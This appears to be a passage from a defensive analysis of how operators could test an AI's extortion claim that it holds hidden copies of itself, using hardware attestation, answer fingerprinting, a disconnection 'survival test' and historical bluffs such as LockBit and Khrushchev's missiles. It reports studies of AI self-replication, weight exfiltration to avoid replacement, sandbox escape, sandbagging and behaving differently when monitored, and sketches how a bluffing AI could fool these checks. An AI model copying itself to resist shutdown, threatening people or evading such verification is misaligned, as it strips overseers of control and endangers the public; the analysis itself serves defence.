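The processor's identifier may be enough to find a copy even without an owner's statement, because the manufacturer or cloud company may have records of where the chip went. The AI can't count on those companies to keep the records secret. The US government can demand them through a national security letter, which forbids the company to tell its customer. The Ritual engineer's post says the government issued more than 11,000 of these letters in 2023.

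Once investigators have found the chip, the host can switch the machine off. Revoking the chip's certificate only invalidates future reports, so the copy would keep running but lose its ability to prove that it exists.

Direct anonymous attestation would let the AI avoid some of this. Birkholz and colleagues describe it as a way to show that a chip belongs to a large set without identifying the chip. But ten anonymous reports may all come from one chip, so the operator again faces the problem of one machine posing as many. The data centre's owner also can't check the chips against its inventory.

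Some anonymous schemes can solve both problems by giving each chip a pseudonym that stays the same throughout one test but changes in the next. The operator could count ten different pseudonyms, and the data centre's owner could put its own chips through the same test and check that none of their pseudonyms matched. This would come close to an ideal demonstration, because it would show that copies were running elsewhere without identifying the chips. But Sakurai notes that all the current major confidential computing systems expose a unique identifier, so an AI using ordinary cloud servers may not have this option. Investigators might also trace the messages to their source.

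Alternatively, the AI could send identifying reports to a neutral third party, which would tell the operator only that there were ten different chips and that none were in the data centre. The architecture Birkholz and colleagues describe allows for such a separate verifier. But the AI would have to trust the third party to keep the identifiers secret from a government trying to prevent a blackout, and it seems unlikely that the third party would do so.

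### When the hardware is already known

Attestation works much better if the inspected party cooperates. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that allows only its own laptops onto its network. The company knows which laptops it owns, so it can reject someone else's healthy laptop of the same make.

An agreement between countries to limit their use of AI could work in a similar way. Each country would declare its data centres and let inspectors record the identifier of every chip. The inspectors could then request reports from those chips, reject reports from any others, and visit the buildings to check for tampering. A country would have no reason to hide a declared chip's identity, because it would have agreed to use known hardware. But the reports couldn't show that the country had no other chips, so the inspectors would need another way to look for undeclared data centres.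 The grid operator faces this harder problem because every machine it wants to learn about is undeclared.

The operator can still use attestation on its own equipment. Birkholz and colleagues list power grids among the systems that could reject commands from any machine that doesn't show it is running approved software. A hidden copy would then need an approved machine as well as a stolen password to send commands to the grid. This would make the AI's threat less likely to succeed whether or not the copies exist, but it wouldn't stop the AI from persuading an authorised employee to send the command.

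## What AI systems have shown they can do, and what that proves

Storage tests and attestation examine machines, but the operator can also look at what the AI does. An AI that wants to prove it has backups could offer three kinds of demonstration. It could copy itself onto a machine that the operator provides, which shows that it has the skill to make copies. It could point to an outside system that answers questions the way only this model would, which shows that the system is running the same model. Or it could keep answering after the developer has cut off every instance the developer knows about, which shows that another instance is still running.

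Only survival comes close to the claim itself, and an AI without hidden copies might be able to imitate all three:

| Demonstration | What it supports | How an AI without hidden copies could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | The AI could have made copies | By having the skill but never having used it |
| Identity | The outside system is the same model | By forwarding the questions to the data centre or the developer's public service |
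| Survival | A copy runs without the known systems | With prewritten messages, a human accomplice, a different model or an instance the developer forgot |

### How well AI systems can copy models

In May 2026, Palisade Research published the most direct test of skill so far, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. The researchers told AI systems to break into a server, copy a model and its supporting software onto it, and start the copy. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests.

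| AI system | Weights it copied | Success, leaving out refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen's | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen's | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen's | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 19% | 7% |
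| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% | 27% |

The Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves, because they run on company servers that the researchers reached only over the internet. The models instead copied a Qwen model, whose weights are public. The 81% therefore measures how well Opus 4.6 installs a model when it already has the files. To copy itself, Opus 4.6 would first have to get its own weights out of guarded servers.

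The Qwen models copied themselves, and their copies made further copies. The researchers rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on the first. It copied itself to the second machine, and each new copy did the same to the next, reaching the fourth after 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. This was one demonstration, so it gives no success rate. In repeated tests of Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third. The later tests started from copies that already worked. If those rates are independent, about 1 attempt in 1,000 would produce all three copies.

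Low rates are less reassuring if an AI can keep trying unnoticed. If each attempt independently has a 19% chance of success, there is an 88% chance that at least one of ten will succeed. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while companies typically take 10 days to detect an intruder, according to a 2024 estimate cited in the paper. The absence of an alarm is therefore not strong evidence that no copies exist. Running a copy is not expensive either. A machine that can run Qwen3.6-27B rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year.

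But the targets were easy. The researchers built the servers for the test, gave each one a single simple weakness and no additional defences, and told the AI which one to attack. An AI acting on its own would have to find a vulnerable machine with enough graphics memory to run it. The researchers did not test this step, which they think is probably the main obstacle.

In some runs, the AI downloaded the public Qwen weights instead of copying the files it had. A claim of redundancy contains five statements, and the first, that the weights exist elsewhere, is always true of a model whose weights are public. The operator of such a model therefore has to focus on whether a copy is running and what that copy could do.

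The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the component skills separately, using the *RepliBench* tasks mentioned earlier. According to AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 of the 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models were succeeding more than 60% of the time. The tasks are simplified, and the best models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing copies and keeping access to them. AISI concluded that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete every step in order without anyone noticing. An AI with a 60% chance at each of four stages would complete all four about 13% of the time.

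AISI's conclusion may already be out of date. The success rate in Palisade's test rose from 6% with Claude Opus 4 to 81% with Opus 4.6, which came out nine months later, although the targets were easy.

### Copies that nobody asked for

Palisade and AISI measured what AI systems can do when told to, while the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested whether they copy themselves without being told to. In the July 2025 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, each AI ran as a service on a cluster (a group of machines managed together) and had to keep the service's workload at a healthy level. Ten of the 21 model set-ups started at least one new instance in every trial.

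This is weaker evidence than it seems. Adding instances under heavy load is a normal use of a cluster, and the researchers supplied a manual for operating it. The commercial models also ran on their developers' servers, and the cluster machines they used had no graphics processors, so the new instances can't have contained the models' weights. They were extra connections to the same models. If a developer had cut off access, all of its model's instances would have stopped working at once.

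Instructions made a big difference to some models. OpenAI's o4-mini started new instances in 90% of trials under the normal instructions, but in only 20% when the researchers told it not to use the cluster's resources. When they added that they would shut it down and replace it if it failed, the rate was 30%. The researchers took this increase as a sign that survival pressure weakens restraint, but with ten trials per condition, the difference between 20% and 30% is a single trial. Claude 3.7 Sonnet started no new instances in either restricted condition.

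The February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes a harder test, in which an automatic process kept removing the AI's instances. To succeed, the AI had to set up a separate service that the process would not affect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in 70% of trials, while 14 of the 21 set-ups never did. Some kept adding instances to the shrinking service. The AI was told that keeping the service available was its "primary mission", so success may show only that it followed instructions. The separate service also ran on the same cluster, so a single blackout might have taken down both.

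AISI had not yet found evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. Attempts did occur in 2024, in situations that researchers had designed to provoke them. Meinke and colleagues found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to outside servers after learning that they would be replaced. Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would face retraining to comply with harmful requests. According to Palisade's paper, the model then took its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. These results are dated, because developers have since released several generations of models, but they show that a model's situation can greatly change how often it tries to copy itself.

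An AI can escape containment without copying itself. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited real security flaws to get out of a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, the incident involved no transfer of weights or replication. An AI that escapes this way may gain access to other computers, but it still runs on its original servers. If the developer turns those servers off, the AI stops, although ordinary programs it has left elsewhere may keep running. The OpenAI model mentioned earlier, which considered arranging its own restart, came closer to making a backup.

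### Why more skill also helps bluffers

As AIs get better at copying themselves, hidden copies become more likely and false claims about them become easier to believe. Suppose 10% of the AIs that might threaten an operator can copy themselves, and half of those have secretly done so. The chance that any one of the AIs that might threaten the operator has hidden copies is then 5%, far below the 25% break-even point given earlier, so the operator should refuse.

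If 80% can copy themselves and half of those have done so, the chance rises to 40% and the operator should give in. Out of 100 such AIs, 40 have copies, and the other 60 get what they want by bluffing. Their bluff would have failed before, but it works now even though they have done nothing to make it more convincing.

Asking an AI to demonstrate that it can copy itself becomes less useful as more AIs gain that skill. In this example, half of the AIs that can copy themselves have done so. When only 10% of AIs have the skill, a successful demonstration raises the chance of hidden copies from 5% to 50%. When 80% have it, the chance rises only from 40% to 50%. No demonstration of skill can raise it above 50%, because the AIs that can copy themselves but never have would perform just as well.

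The assumption that half of capable AIs have made copies is invented, and it is probably much too high if AIs rarely copy themselves unasked. If 80% of AIs are capable but only 1 in 20 of those have made copies, the chance that an AI has copies is 4%, and the operator should still refuse. Evidence about willingness therefore matters as much as evidence about skill, but there is much less of it.

A failed demonstration can also be evidence against an AI's claim to have copies, because an AI making that claim wants to look capable and has little reason to fail on purpose. A person could still have made the copies for it. Failure is less informative when an AI may be hiding copies, since it would then have a reason to fail.

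### Recognising a model by its answers

Developers can often recognise a model by its habits. For example, most models might answer "lavender" when asked to name a smell in one word, while another tends to answer "petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground, each time it is asked.

Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, used this to build profiles of 94 models. He put 96 such questions to each model, usually eight times, and counted the answers. Given answers from an unknown system, the test looks for the model most likely to have produced them. It estimates the probability of each answer as

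(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V),

where n is how often the model gave that answer before, N is how many answers to the question are in its profile, and V is the number of different answers from all the models, plus one. Adding 0.1 means that a new answer doesn't rule a model out completely.

Suppose V is 10 and two models have each answered eight times. Model A answered "petrichor" six times and Model B never did. The estimated probability of that answer is 6.1 / 9, or 68%, for Model A and 0.1 / 9, or about 1%, for Model B. If the unknown system answers "petrichor" once, that multiplies the odds that it is Model A rather than Model B by 61. The test combines this with the evidence from all the other questions.

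The test identified the right model 28% of the time when it used one answer to each of 5 questions. Accuracy rose to 78% with 20 questions, 92.5% with 40 and 98% with all 96, compared with about 1% for guessing. *DistDNA* (2026) reports similar accuracy from longer responses. Its method used four responses to each of 20 prompts and correctly identified 208 of 212 samples (98%) from 106 online services.

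These tests choose the closest match from a list, but the system at the outside address might be a model that isn't on the list. The developer therefore needs a test that can rule out a match. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes how to build one. The developer collects answers from a trusted instance, measures how much the unknown system's answers differ from them, and accepts the match if the difference is below a threshold. Comparing two halves of one model's answers shows how often the test would reject the real model, and comparing different models shows how often it would accept the wrong one.

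A stricter threshold lets in fewer impostors but rejects more genuine models. Parikh reports that a test of this kind by Bruckner, at the threshold where the two error rates are equal, passes 7.3% of impostors and rejects 7.3% of genuine models. A genuine model is therefore about 13 times as likely to pass as an impostor (92.7 / 7.3). If the developer initially sees a 20% chance that the system is the same model, a pass raises it to 76%.

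Identification errors are more common when a model has extra instructions, as a hidden copy probably would. Parikh tested 14 models on 31 questions, asking each question twice. The test identified the models 98% of the time without extra instructions, but 86% after they were told to be "Ava, a friendly assistant". Asking each question four times raised the 86% to 91%.

Tests that look for any difference from the official model can do much worse. According to figures Parikh cites, two of them wrongly rejected honest models 67% and 53% of the time when a prompt was added. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) uses one of the two, Model Equality Testing, to check unofficial services that resell access to AI models. The researchers set it to reject a true match only 5% of the time, but that rate assumes the two systems run under the same conditions. Passing the test also doesn't prove that a service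 is running the right model, because the test compares only the answers the researchers sampled.

Moving a model to other hardware seems to cause less trouble. In a blind trial, Parikh's test identified all ten models running on a second company's servers. He then checked 96 services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, and 92 matched the model they claimed to offer. Some declared that they had rounded their weights to save computing power. A hidden copy with rounded weights would fail a proof of possession, but this kind of test could still recognise it.

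One of the other four services claimed to be Llama 4 Maverick but was Gemma 4. The test ranked Maverick 91st out of 94 possible matches, so it can easily catch a careless substitution. Parikh's questions are public, so a more careful bluffing AI could give a different model a list of the answers the AI usually gives. It might also use a close relative of itself. Parikh found that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own model, and a Qwen model are each other's closest match, but he notes that this does not prove one comes from the other.

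Even a perfect test of which model is answering could not show that a hidden copy exists, because all instances of a model have the same habits. An outside address that answers questions might be forwarding them to the data centre or to the service the developer runs for customers. To rule this out, the developer has to disconnect both.

### The survival test

A survival test isolates every known instance of the AI and checks whether the same AI still answers. It could work like this:

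1. The developer lists every running instance and stored copy it knows about, including customer services, test servers and backups.
2. It disconnects all of them from outside networks at the same moment.
3. It then writes new questions and sends them to the address that the AI has given.
4. It checks whether the answers are correct, arrive quickly and match the model's habits.
5. It repeats the questions at times the AI could not have predicted.

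Nobody appears to have run this test on an AI that claimed to have hidden copies. The closest evidence comes from Palisade. Its researchers saved working copies, started them as separate hosts and found that some could make further copies. A copy can therefore work without the original, but the researchers knew where all the copies were.

The questions have to be fresh because the AI may know the test is coming. It could set a rented server to send the message "I am still here" an hour after the disconnection. It could also leave prepared answers. All 96 of Parikh's questions would fit on a few pages, and a simple program could reply to them with the AI's favourite words. If the developer instead picks 40 questions at random from an unpublished pool of 10,000, and the AI has prepared for 1,000 of them, the program will have answers to only about four.

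Some questions should also depend on something that didn't exist before the disconnection, such as a new random number or a photograph taken that morning. A correct answer proves that something composed it after the disconnection, but a short program can repeat a random number. The developer therefore needs tasks that are new and difficult, such as finding the fault in a program that an engineer has just written. It can give the same tasks to an official copy running offline and compare the answers.

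A human accomplice could answer a few fresh questions. Asking for hundreds of answers within a minute would rule out a person working alone, but not one with access to another AI.

A different model is harder to rule out, because it can answer fresh questions quickly and well. The AI might have left that model notes on the threat and instructions for imitating the AI's style. Identity questions help, but the published error rates come mostly from services that were not designed to imitate another model. The developer should expect more mistakes with one that was told to do so.

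An instance that the developer overlooked, perhaps on an old test server or at a partner company, would be the most convincing of all, since it really is the same model. The AI's claim would then be partly true, because something would survive the loss of the known systems. But the developer could probably shut this instance down after finding it, and it may be in the same building as the others. A forgotten network connection could be equally misleading, because a reply could then come from the data centre itself. Switching off the data centre's machines would rule this out, but it wouldn't rule out an overlooked instance elsewhere.

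Passing the test should still count for a lot if the questioning is careful. Suppose half of the AIs with hidden copies would pass, but only 5% of those without them would. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises the chance of hidden copies from 20% to 71%. If the questions were predictable, perhaps 40% of the AIs without copies would pass. The ratio would then be only 1.25, and a pass would raise the chance to 24%, just below the break-even point.

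Silence is much less informative. With the careful version of the test, it lowers the chance that a hidden copy exists only from 20% to 12%. A copy may stay quiet to avoid being traced, or may not have started yet. Similarly, a one-hour test would have missed Heathrow's other electricity supplies, because the airport needed much longer to switch to them.

Disconnecting the data centre also differs from a blackout, because a hidden copy elsewhere on the same grid would keep running during the test but lose power if the AI carried out its threat. The test might even provoke the attack it is meant to assess, because disconnecting the AI is close to what the AI has told the operator not to do.

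### Whether to believe what the AI says about itself

The evidence on whether AIs are reliably honest about themselves is mixed, so we can't settle the question simply by asking an AI whether it has hidden copies. Nobody appears to have tested how often AIs lie about backups when lying would benefit them.

AISI has looked for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly in a test. Models can do this when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automatic monitors. AISI also searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for models that planned to sandbag without being told to, and found none. This is only mildly reassuring, because the search relied on models writing down their intentions. In a few cases, models noticed that they were being tested and behaved differently.

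AISI also tried probes that look for signs of sandbagging in a model's internal activity. A reliable probe could be the imperfect lie detector described earlier. The probes worked well on small models but were less accurate on a larger model doing a more complicated task. An AI making threats would probably be more like the larger model.

The July 2025 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* comes closer to testing false self-reports. The researchers told models either that their developers were monitoring them or that nobody was, and asked them to judge whether their own responses were safe. A model that adjusted its answers to look good would presumably call more of its responses safe when told it was monitored. In 20 of the 22 set-ups, the model called fewer safe. One Qwen model, QwQ-32b, labelled 43% of its responses safe when told it was monitored and 54% when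 told it was not.

This result doesn't show that monitoring makes models honest, because most were slightly less accurate when monitored and may just have become more cautious. The responses also seem to have come from an existing collection rather than from the models themselves, so they are weak evidence of what a model would say about its own actions.

In another experiment, the researchers used tricks designed to make models answer harmful requests. DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful answers 13% of the time when told it was monitored and 35% when told it was not. Most models showed a much smaller difference or none. Still, the operator will be dealing with an AI that knows it is being watched, and its good behaviour then may be weak evidence of what it has done elsewhere.

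A good record may not carry over to the next version of a model. The February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports that models became dishonest in unrelated areas when as little as 1% to 5% of their additional training data contained bad examples.

An honest AI can also be wrong about its own copies. In one trial of the test with disappearing instances, Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up a separate service that worked. It then saw that the old service was still shrinking, wrongly concluded that it had more to do, and set up another. In a different trial, Qwen3-32B tried to create the same new service twice without checking whether the first attempt had succeeded. If an operator had asked either model how many working backups it had, it could have sincerely given the wrong number.

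## Past claims of hidden reserves

Gangs and governments have made claims about hidden reserves for decades, and in several cases a police raid, a satellite or an invasion later revealed what they had.

### LockBit's backup servers

The ransomware gang LockBit claimed to have working backups a few days after police seized its servers. This is the closest known case to an AI claiming redundancy while under attack. LockBit supplied software and websites to hackers called affiliates, who carried out the attacks and gave the gang 20% of the ransoms. According to Trend Micro's *Unveiling the Fallout*, LockBit was responsible for between a quarter and a third of all ransomware attacks in 2023. The gang listed victims next to countdown clocks on its leak site and published their files if they did not pay in time.

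On February 19, 2024, police from several countries took over the LockBit gang's leak site in an operation called Cronos. They gained control of 28 servers, Tech Monitor reported, and obtained the gang's source code, private messages and stolen data. Within a day, LockBit's leader, who went by LockBitSupp, wrote on a criminal forum that he would rebuild and that he still had the data.

On February 24, he published a letter on a new leak site. He admitted that he had been too lazy to update PHP, a programming language used on many websites, and said the police had probably broken into his two main servers that way. But he wrote that his "servers with backup blogs that did not have PHP installed are unaffected", a passage Pearson quoted for Reuters. Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA), which led the operation, replied that the gang "remains completely compromised".

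The letter combined three claims: that some servers had survived, that the stolen data had survived, and that the gang could carry on as before.

The first claim was at least partly true. LockBitSupp named specific backup addresses, and Help Net Security's *LockBit leak site is back online* confirmed the site had returned on backup domains. But a gang that had lost everything could probably have set up a website in five days. Forum members noticed that the new site still used PHP, which suggests it was not simply one of the untouched servers.

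The second statement came with a deadline, so outsiders could test it. LockBit had stolen files from Fulton County, Georgia, including sealed court records, and threatened to publish them on February 29. When the deadline passed, the county's entry disappeared from the site. LockBitSupp told KrebsOnSecurity (2024) that the county had paid, and as proof said he had deleted the data instead of publishing it. The county said that neither it nor anyone on its behalf had paid. Brett Callow, an analyst at the security company Emsisoft, thought LockBit had probably lost all the data it stole before the seizure.

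The missed deadline is decent evidence for Callow's view, because LockBit badly needed to show that it still had the files. Suppose a gang with the files would miss such a deadline 30% of the time, perhaps because somebody had paid in secret, while a gang without them would always miss it. If the chance that LockBit had the files was 50% before the deadline, it falls to 23% afterward. It should not fall to zero, because, as KrebsOnSecurity had pointed out four days earlier, the police believed that LockBit never deleted stolen data and so had to assume it had another copy hidden somewhere. LockBit later published files from some victims it had not listed before. Trend Micro found that somebody had altered dates in these files to make them look recent, which suggests that at least some older data had survived.

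The third statement was the most misleading. Trend Micro checked the 95 victims then listed on LockBit's new site against older posts and the dates on leaked files. More than two-thirds came from attacks before the seizure. About a tenth were victims of other gangs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *LockBit Scrambles After Takedown, Repopulates Leak Site with Old Breaches*. Seven listings disappeared before Trend Micro could date them, and for another 14 the only public evidence was LockBit's own posts. These groups add up to roughly all 95, so Trend Micro had confirmed few or no listings as new attacks. It did find one small cluster of new attacks in the three weeks after the seizure, apparently aimed at South Korea. The ransom demand in one victim's chat was only $2,800.

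### What the backups could not replace

LockBit mainly lacked people willing to work with it. When affiliates logged in after the seizure, they found a personal message in which the police said they might be in touch. The police also published the affiliates' usernames and showed that LockBit had kept data it had promised to delete. According to the National Crime Agency's May 2024 statement, *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*, the number of active affiliates had fallen from 194 to 69, and monthly attacks in the UK had fallen by 73%.

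This was a common-cause failure that an engineer could easily miss. LockBit's servers may have been independent, but they all depended on the same affiliates and reputation. An AI's hidden copies could similarly all depend on one human accomplice, who might lose their nerve after a police visit.

The NCA and Trend Micro both took part in the operation, so they had some reason to play up its success. The figures on affiliates and UK attacks are the NCA's own. But anyone with a record of LockBit's old posts could spot the reposted victims, and Callow noticed within days that the gang seemed to be recycling old incidents.

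The gang also seemed to be still active because, a few days after the seizure, the security companies Sophos and Huntress saw hackers using LockBit's ransomware. Huntress said it could not tie these attacks directly to the gang. An older version of the software had leaked, so anybody could have used it, and Trend Micro left attacks with the leaked version out of its count. Similarly, if a model's weights are public, finding a copy on an outside server would not show that the AI making the threat had put it there.

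Observers made mistakes in both directions. Dark Reading's *LockBit's Leak Site Reemerges, a Week After 'Complete Compromise'* attributed the gang's quick recovery to untouched backups, although the main evidence for this was the gang's letter and a working website. Callow rightly doubted the letter but wrongly expected the LockBit name to disappear.

### LockBit's return

LockBit stayed weak for more than a year. Techzine reported that in May 2025 somebody broke into its control panel and published a database listing 75 administrators and affiliates and their unencrypted passwords. According to heise, the server was running an outdated version of PHP, although it is unclear whether the intruder got in that way. LockBitSupp again said that the stolen data was safe. Red Hot Cyber wrote that no new victims appeared on the leak site after that month and that the gang's servers looked abandoned.

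Then, in September 2025, the gang launched a new version of its software, LockBit 5.0, and began recruiting affiliates again for a deposit of about $500. The number of victims it listed rose sharply:

| Period | Victims listed | How far to trust the number |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks after the 2024 seizure | 95 | More than two-thirds were reposts |
| December 2025 | More than 110 | Only 48 seemed to be new |
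| January to March 2026 | 163 | Some may be recycled or invented |
| June 2026 | 26 and 33 in consecutive weeks | Unverified |
| Early August to early September 2026 | 4 to 10 a week | Unverified |

The December figures come from LeMagIT's *Ransomware : comment LockBit met en scène son retour* (2026). Nearly 40 of the listings were organisations that an earlier leak of LockBit's data had exposed, and others had appeared on rival gangs' sites. LeMagIT still thought the comeback was more than a bluff, because a company that runs school catering in Milan had confirmed an attack in late November. The 18 new cases it could date from their file lists were spread from August to November. LockBit had apparently saved up several months of attacks and announced them in batches, which made a gradual recovery look sudden.

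Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026) ranked LockBit fourth among all gangs in the first quarter of 2026 and said its comeback was confirmed. It counted 79 victims in the previous quarter, fewer than LeMagIT found in December alone, so the totals vary greatly by source. The numbers for June and after come from IntelFusions' *LockBit leads a four-fold jump in Dutch leak-site listings* (2026), which treats every listing as a claim written by criminals. In July 2026, SC Media's *Operation Cronos dismantled LockBit ransomware group by undermining affiliate trust* (2026) still described the police operation as a success that had greatly reduced LockBit's attacks.

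The comeback does not make the 2024 letter true, because LockBitSupp claimed that the gang had survived the seizure with its abilities intact, but it needed 19 months, new software and new recruits to return in a serious way. How much this difference matters depends on the defender's problem. A grid operator facing a blackout tonight needs to know what the AI can do in the next few hours, while a developer who wants to be rid of the AI for good also has to worry about a slow recovery.

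### Botnets that came back with help

Criminals can also recover without a working backup of their own. Emotet was a botnet, a network of infected computers that its operators controlled remotely and used to spread other gangs' malware. In January 2021, the operators lost the servers that controlled it, and the police later removed the malware from infected machines. Ten months after the takedown, The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* reported that another botnet, TrickBot, was installing Emotet on computers TrickBot had already infected.

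According to Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues, TrickBot had itself survived a takedown and had infected more than 140,000 victims since. Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* cites researchers who attribute Emotet's return largely to the operators of Conti, a ransomware gang that had relied on Emotet to get into victims' networks. By March 2022, Black Lotus Labs (2022) had counted about 130,000 infected machines in 179 countries since Emotet's return. That was about 8% of the old Emotet's total of more than 1.6 million, although the two figures cover periods of different lengths.

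In these cases the overconfident claims came from the defenders. When the FBI took down another botnet, Qakbot, in August 2023, a US attorney said that the seizures would stop it from "resurrecting". Lyons reported in The Register that it was back three months later. The US Justice Department alleges that Qakbot's leader also switched to a method that needed no botnet, in which his group flooded companies with spam and then tricked employees into granting access to their computers. The group allegedly did this as recently as January 2025.

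The officials knew which servers they had seized and which machines they had cleaned, but not which other gangs would find it worthwhile to bring the Emotet botnet back, or what its owners would do without it. An operator who had deleted every hidden copy of an AI could likewise overlook somebody with a reason to restore it. That person would still need the weights, so Emotet is a better warning about accomplices and forgotten files than about an AI with no copies left anywhere.

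### The Armada Collective's empty threats

In March 2016, businesses began receiving emails from a group calling itself the Armada Collective. The group threatened to knock their websites offline by flooding them with traffic unless they paid 10 to 50 bitcoin, then worth about $4,600 to $23,000. It claimed that its attacks could exceed one terabit per second and that no protection would stop them.

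More than 100 customers and potential customers of Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from such attacks, reported receiving the emails. Prince (2016), in *Empty DDoS Threats*, wrote that neither Cloudflare nor the other protection companies it consulted had found any attack by the group, although nearly all the recipients they knew of had refused to pay. If 100 companies refused and none were attacked, the group probably carried out fewer than 3% of its threats, since at a rate of 3% the chance of seeing no attacks would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. This calculation treats each threat as a separate decision, but the group may have been unable to attack anyone.

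Victims of the emails still sent more than $100,000, according to an analyst at Chainalysis, which tracks bitcoin payments. That equals about 22 companies paying the smallest demand.

Recipients could have checked two clues at the time. SecurityWeek noted that the original Armada Collective usually launched a small attack before demanding money, whereas this group did not. In terms of the ransomware signalling model described earlier, it skipped a proof that a real attacker could have given with little effort. The group also asked several victims to send the same amount to the same bitcoin address, so it could not tell who had paid and could not have spared those companies while attacking the ones that refused.

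A company that received one email could easily miss the second clue, because it had no others to compare it with. Cloudflare could see the pattern because it had more than 100 emails. A grid operator facing the first AI to claim hidden copies would also have nothing to compare the claim with, but if several operators had received such claims, they could learn a lot by sharing the details.

The emails probably worked because the group borrowed a frightening name. The original Armada Collective did attack its victims, although it too exaggerated. It claimed it could send 500 gigabits per second, but Cloudflare and its competitors never saw more than 60. Police had arrested suspected members in January 2016, two months before the new emails began. *Lizard Squad Ransom Threats* (Paine, 2016) reports that after Cloudflare exposed the copycats, the emails stopped and similar ones appeared under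 the name of another well-known group. An AI with no copies might likewise point to a real case of another AI escaping, which would make its claim sound more plausible without adding any evidence for it.

Some of these threats may be real. Bambenek (2016) advised recipients in *DDoS Extortion* that such threats were almost always empty, but Prince warned that several other groups were carrying out theirs at the time.

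### Khrushchev's missing missiles

The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite on a version of the same rocket that October. Over the next few years, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed to have far more of these missiles than he did. In January 1959 he announced that they were in mass production, and that November he told journalists that a single factory had turned out 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year.

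Even in 1961, the Soviet Union had only a handful of launch pads for missiles that could reach the United States. The missiles were enormous and took hours to prepare for launch. Khrushchev's son Sergei later recalled asking his father how he could boast about missiles when the country had only two or three. His father replied that what mattered was that the Americans believed it.

American analysts had little evidence. U-2 spy planes flew over the Soviet Union from 1956 until May 1960, when the Soviets shot one down. Their photographs showed the test range but no large missile force. The flights had covered only part of the country, so the analysts relied heavily on estimates of how many missiles Soviet factories could make. In June 1961, the main US intelligence estimate was that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers. The Air Force thought there were more, while the Army and Navy thought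 there were only a few.

Satellite photographs settled the argument. The United States recovered its first film from a spy satellite in August 1960, and by the following summer its satellites had photographed much of the area where missiles might be. In September 1961, the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still too high. The next month, Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, said in a speech that the United States was well ahead. He did not mention the satellites, which remained secret. A defender can therefore expose a bluff without revealing how it found out, but people then have to take its word.

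The analysts' main mistake was to treat evidence that the Soviet Union could build a large rocket as evidence of how many it had built. Sputnik showed only that it could build one of the right size. Similarly, the tests in which AIs copy a model onto another machine show that an AI can make copies, but not how many hidden copies exist.

They may also have given too little weight to their failure to find missiles. Suppose a search covers 20% of the possible hiding places. If there is one missile site, the search will miss it 80% of the time. If there are 20 sites scattered at random, the chance of missing them all is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. Even a patchy search that finds nothing is therefore good evidence against a large reserve, though not against a small one. The argument is weaker if all the sites are in places the planes could not reach, or if an AI puts all its copies with a cloud company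 that refuses to let investigators look.

Khrushchev's bluff failed to force the Western powers out of Berlin, which was what he wanted most. It also helped frighten the United States into building more missiles, so the Soviet Union was further behind when the truth came out. Historians often give this gap as one of his reasons for sending shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962. He had the motive Fearon described for exaggerating strength, but he seems to have underestimated how his opponent would react. An AI that bluffs about hidden copies could similarly provoke a search or shutdown it would otherwise have avoided.

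### Iraq's missing weapons

Iraq was in the opposite position before the 2003 war, because it denied having a hidden reserve and the denial was true. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s. After it lost the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations ordered it to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its nuclear programme. Iraq destroyed many of its weapons that summer without telling inspectors or keeping complete records. It also lied for years about its biological weapons programme. In December 2002 it gave the United Nations a declaration of about 12,000 pages, saying it had no banned weapons left.

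Few governments believed it. US intelligence agencies had concluded two months earlier that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States set up to search the country afterwards, found no stockpiles, only a small number of shells left over from before 1991. The war killed well over 100,000 Iraqis and about 4,500 American soldiers. The American government had other reasons for wanting to remove Saddam Hussein, so it might have invaded even if it had believed him.

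Before the invasion, there was evidence on both sides. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, reported in January 2003 that an Iraqi air force document showed 6,500 fewer chemical bombs used in the 1980s than Iraq had declared, and he described these bombs as unaccounted for. We would also expect missing records from a country that had destroyed weapons secretly and in a hurry, but many people took the gap to mean that the bombs still existed. But the inspectors found no stockpiles in more than 700 inspections between November 2002 and March 2003.

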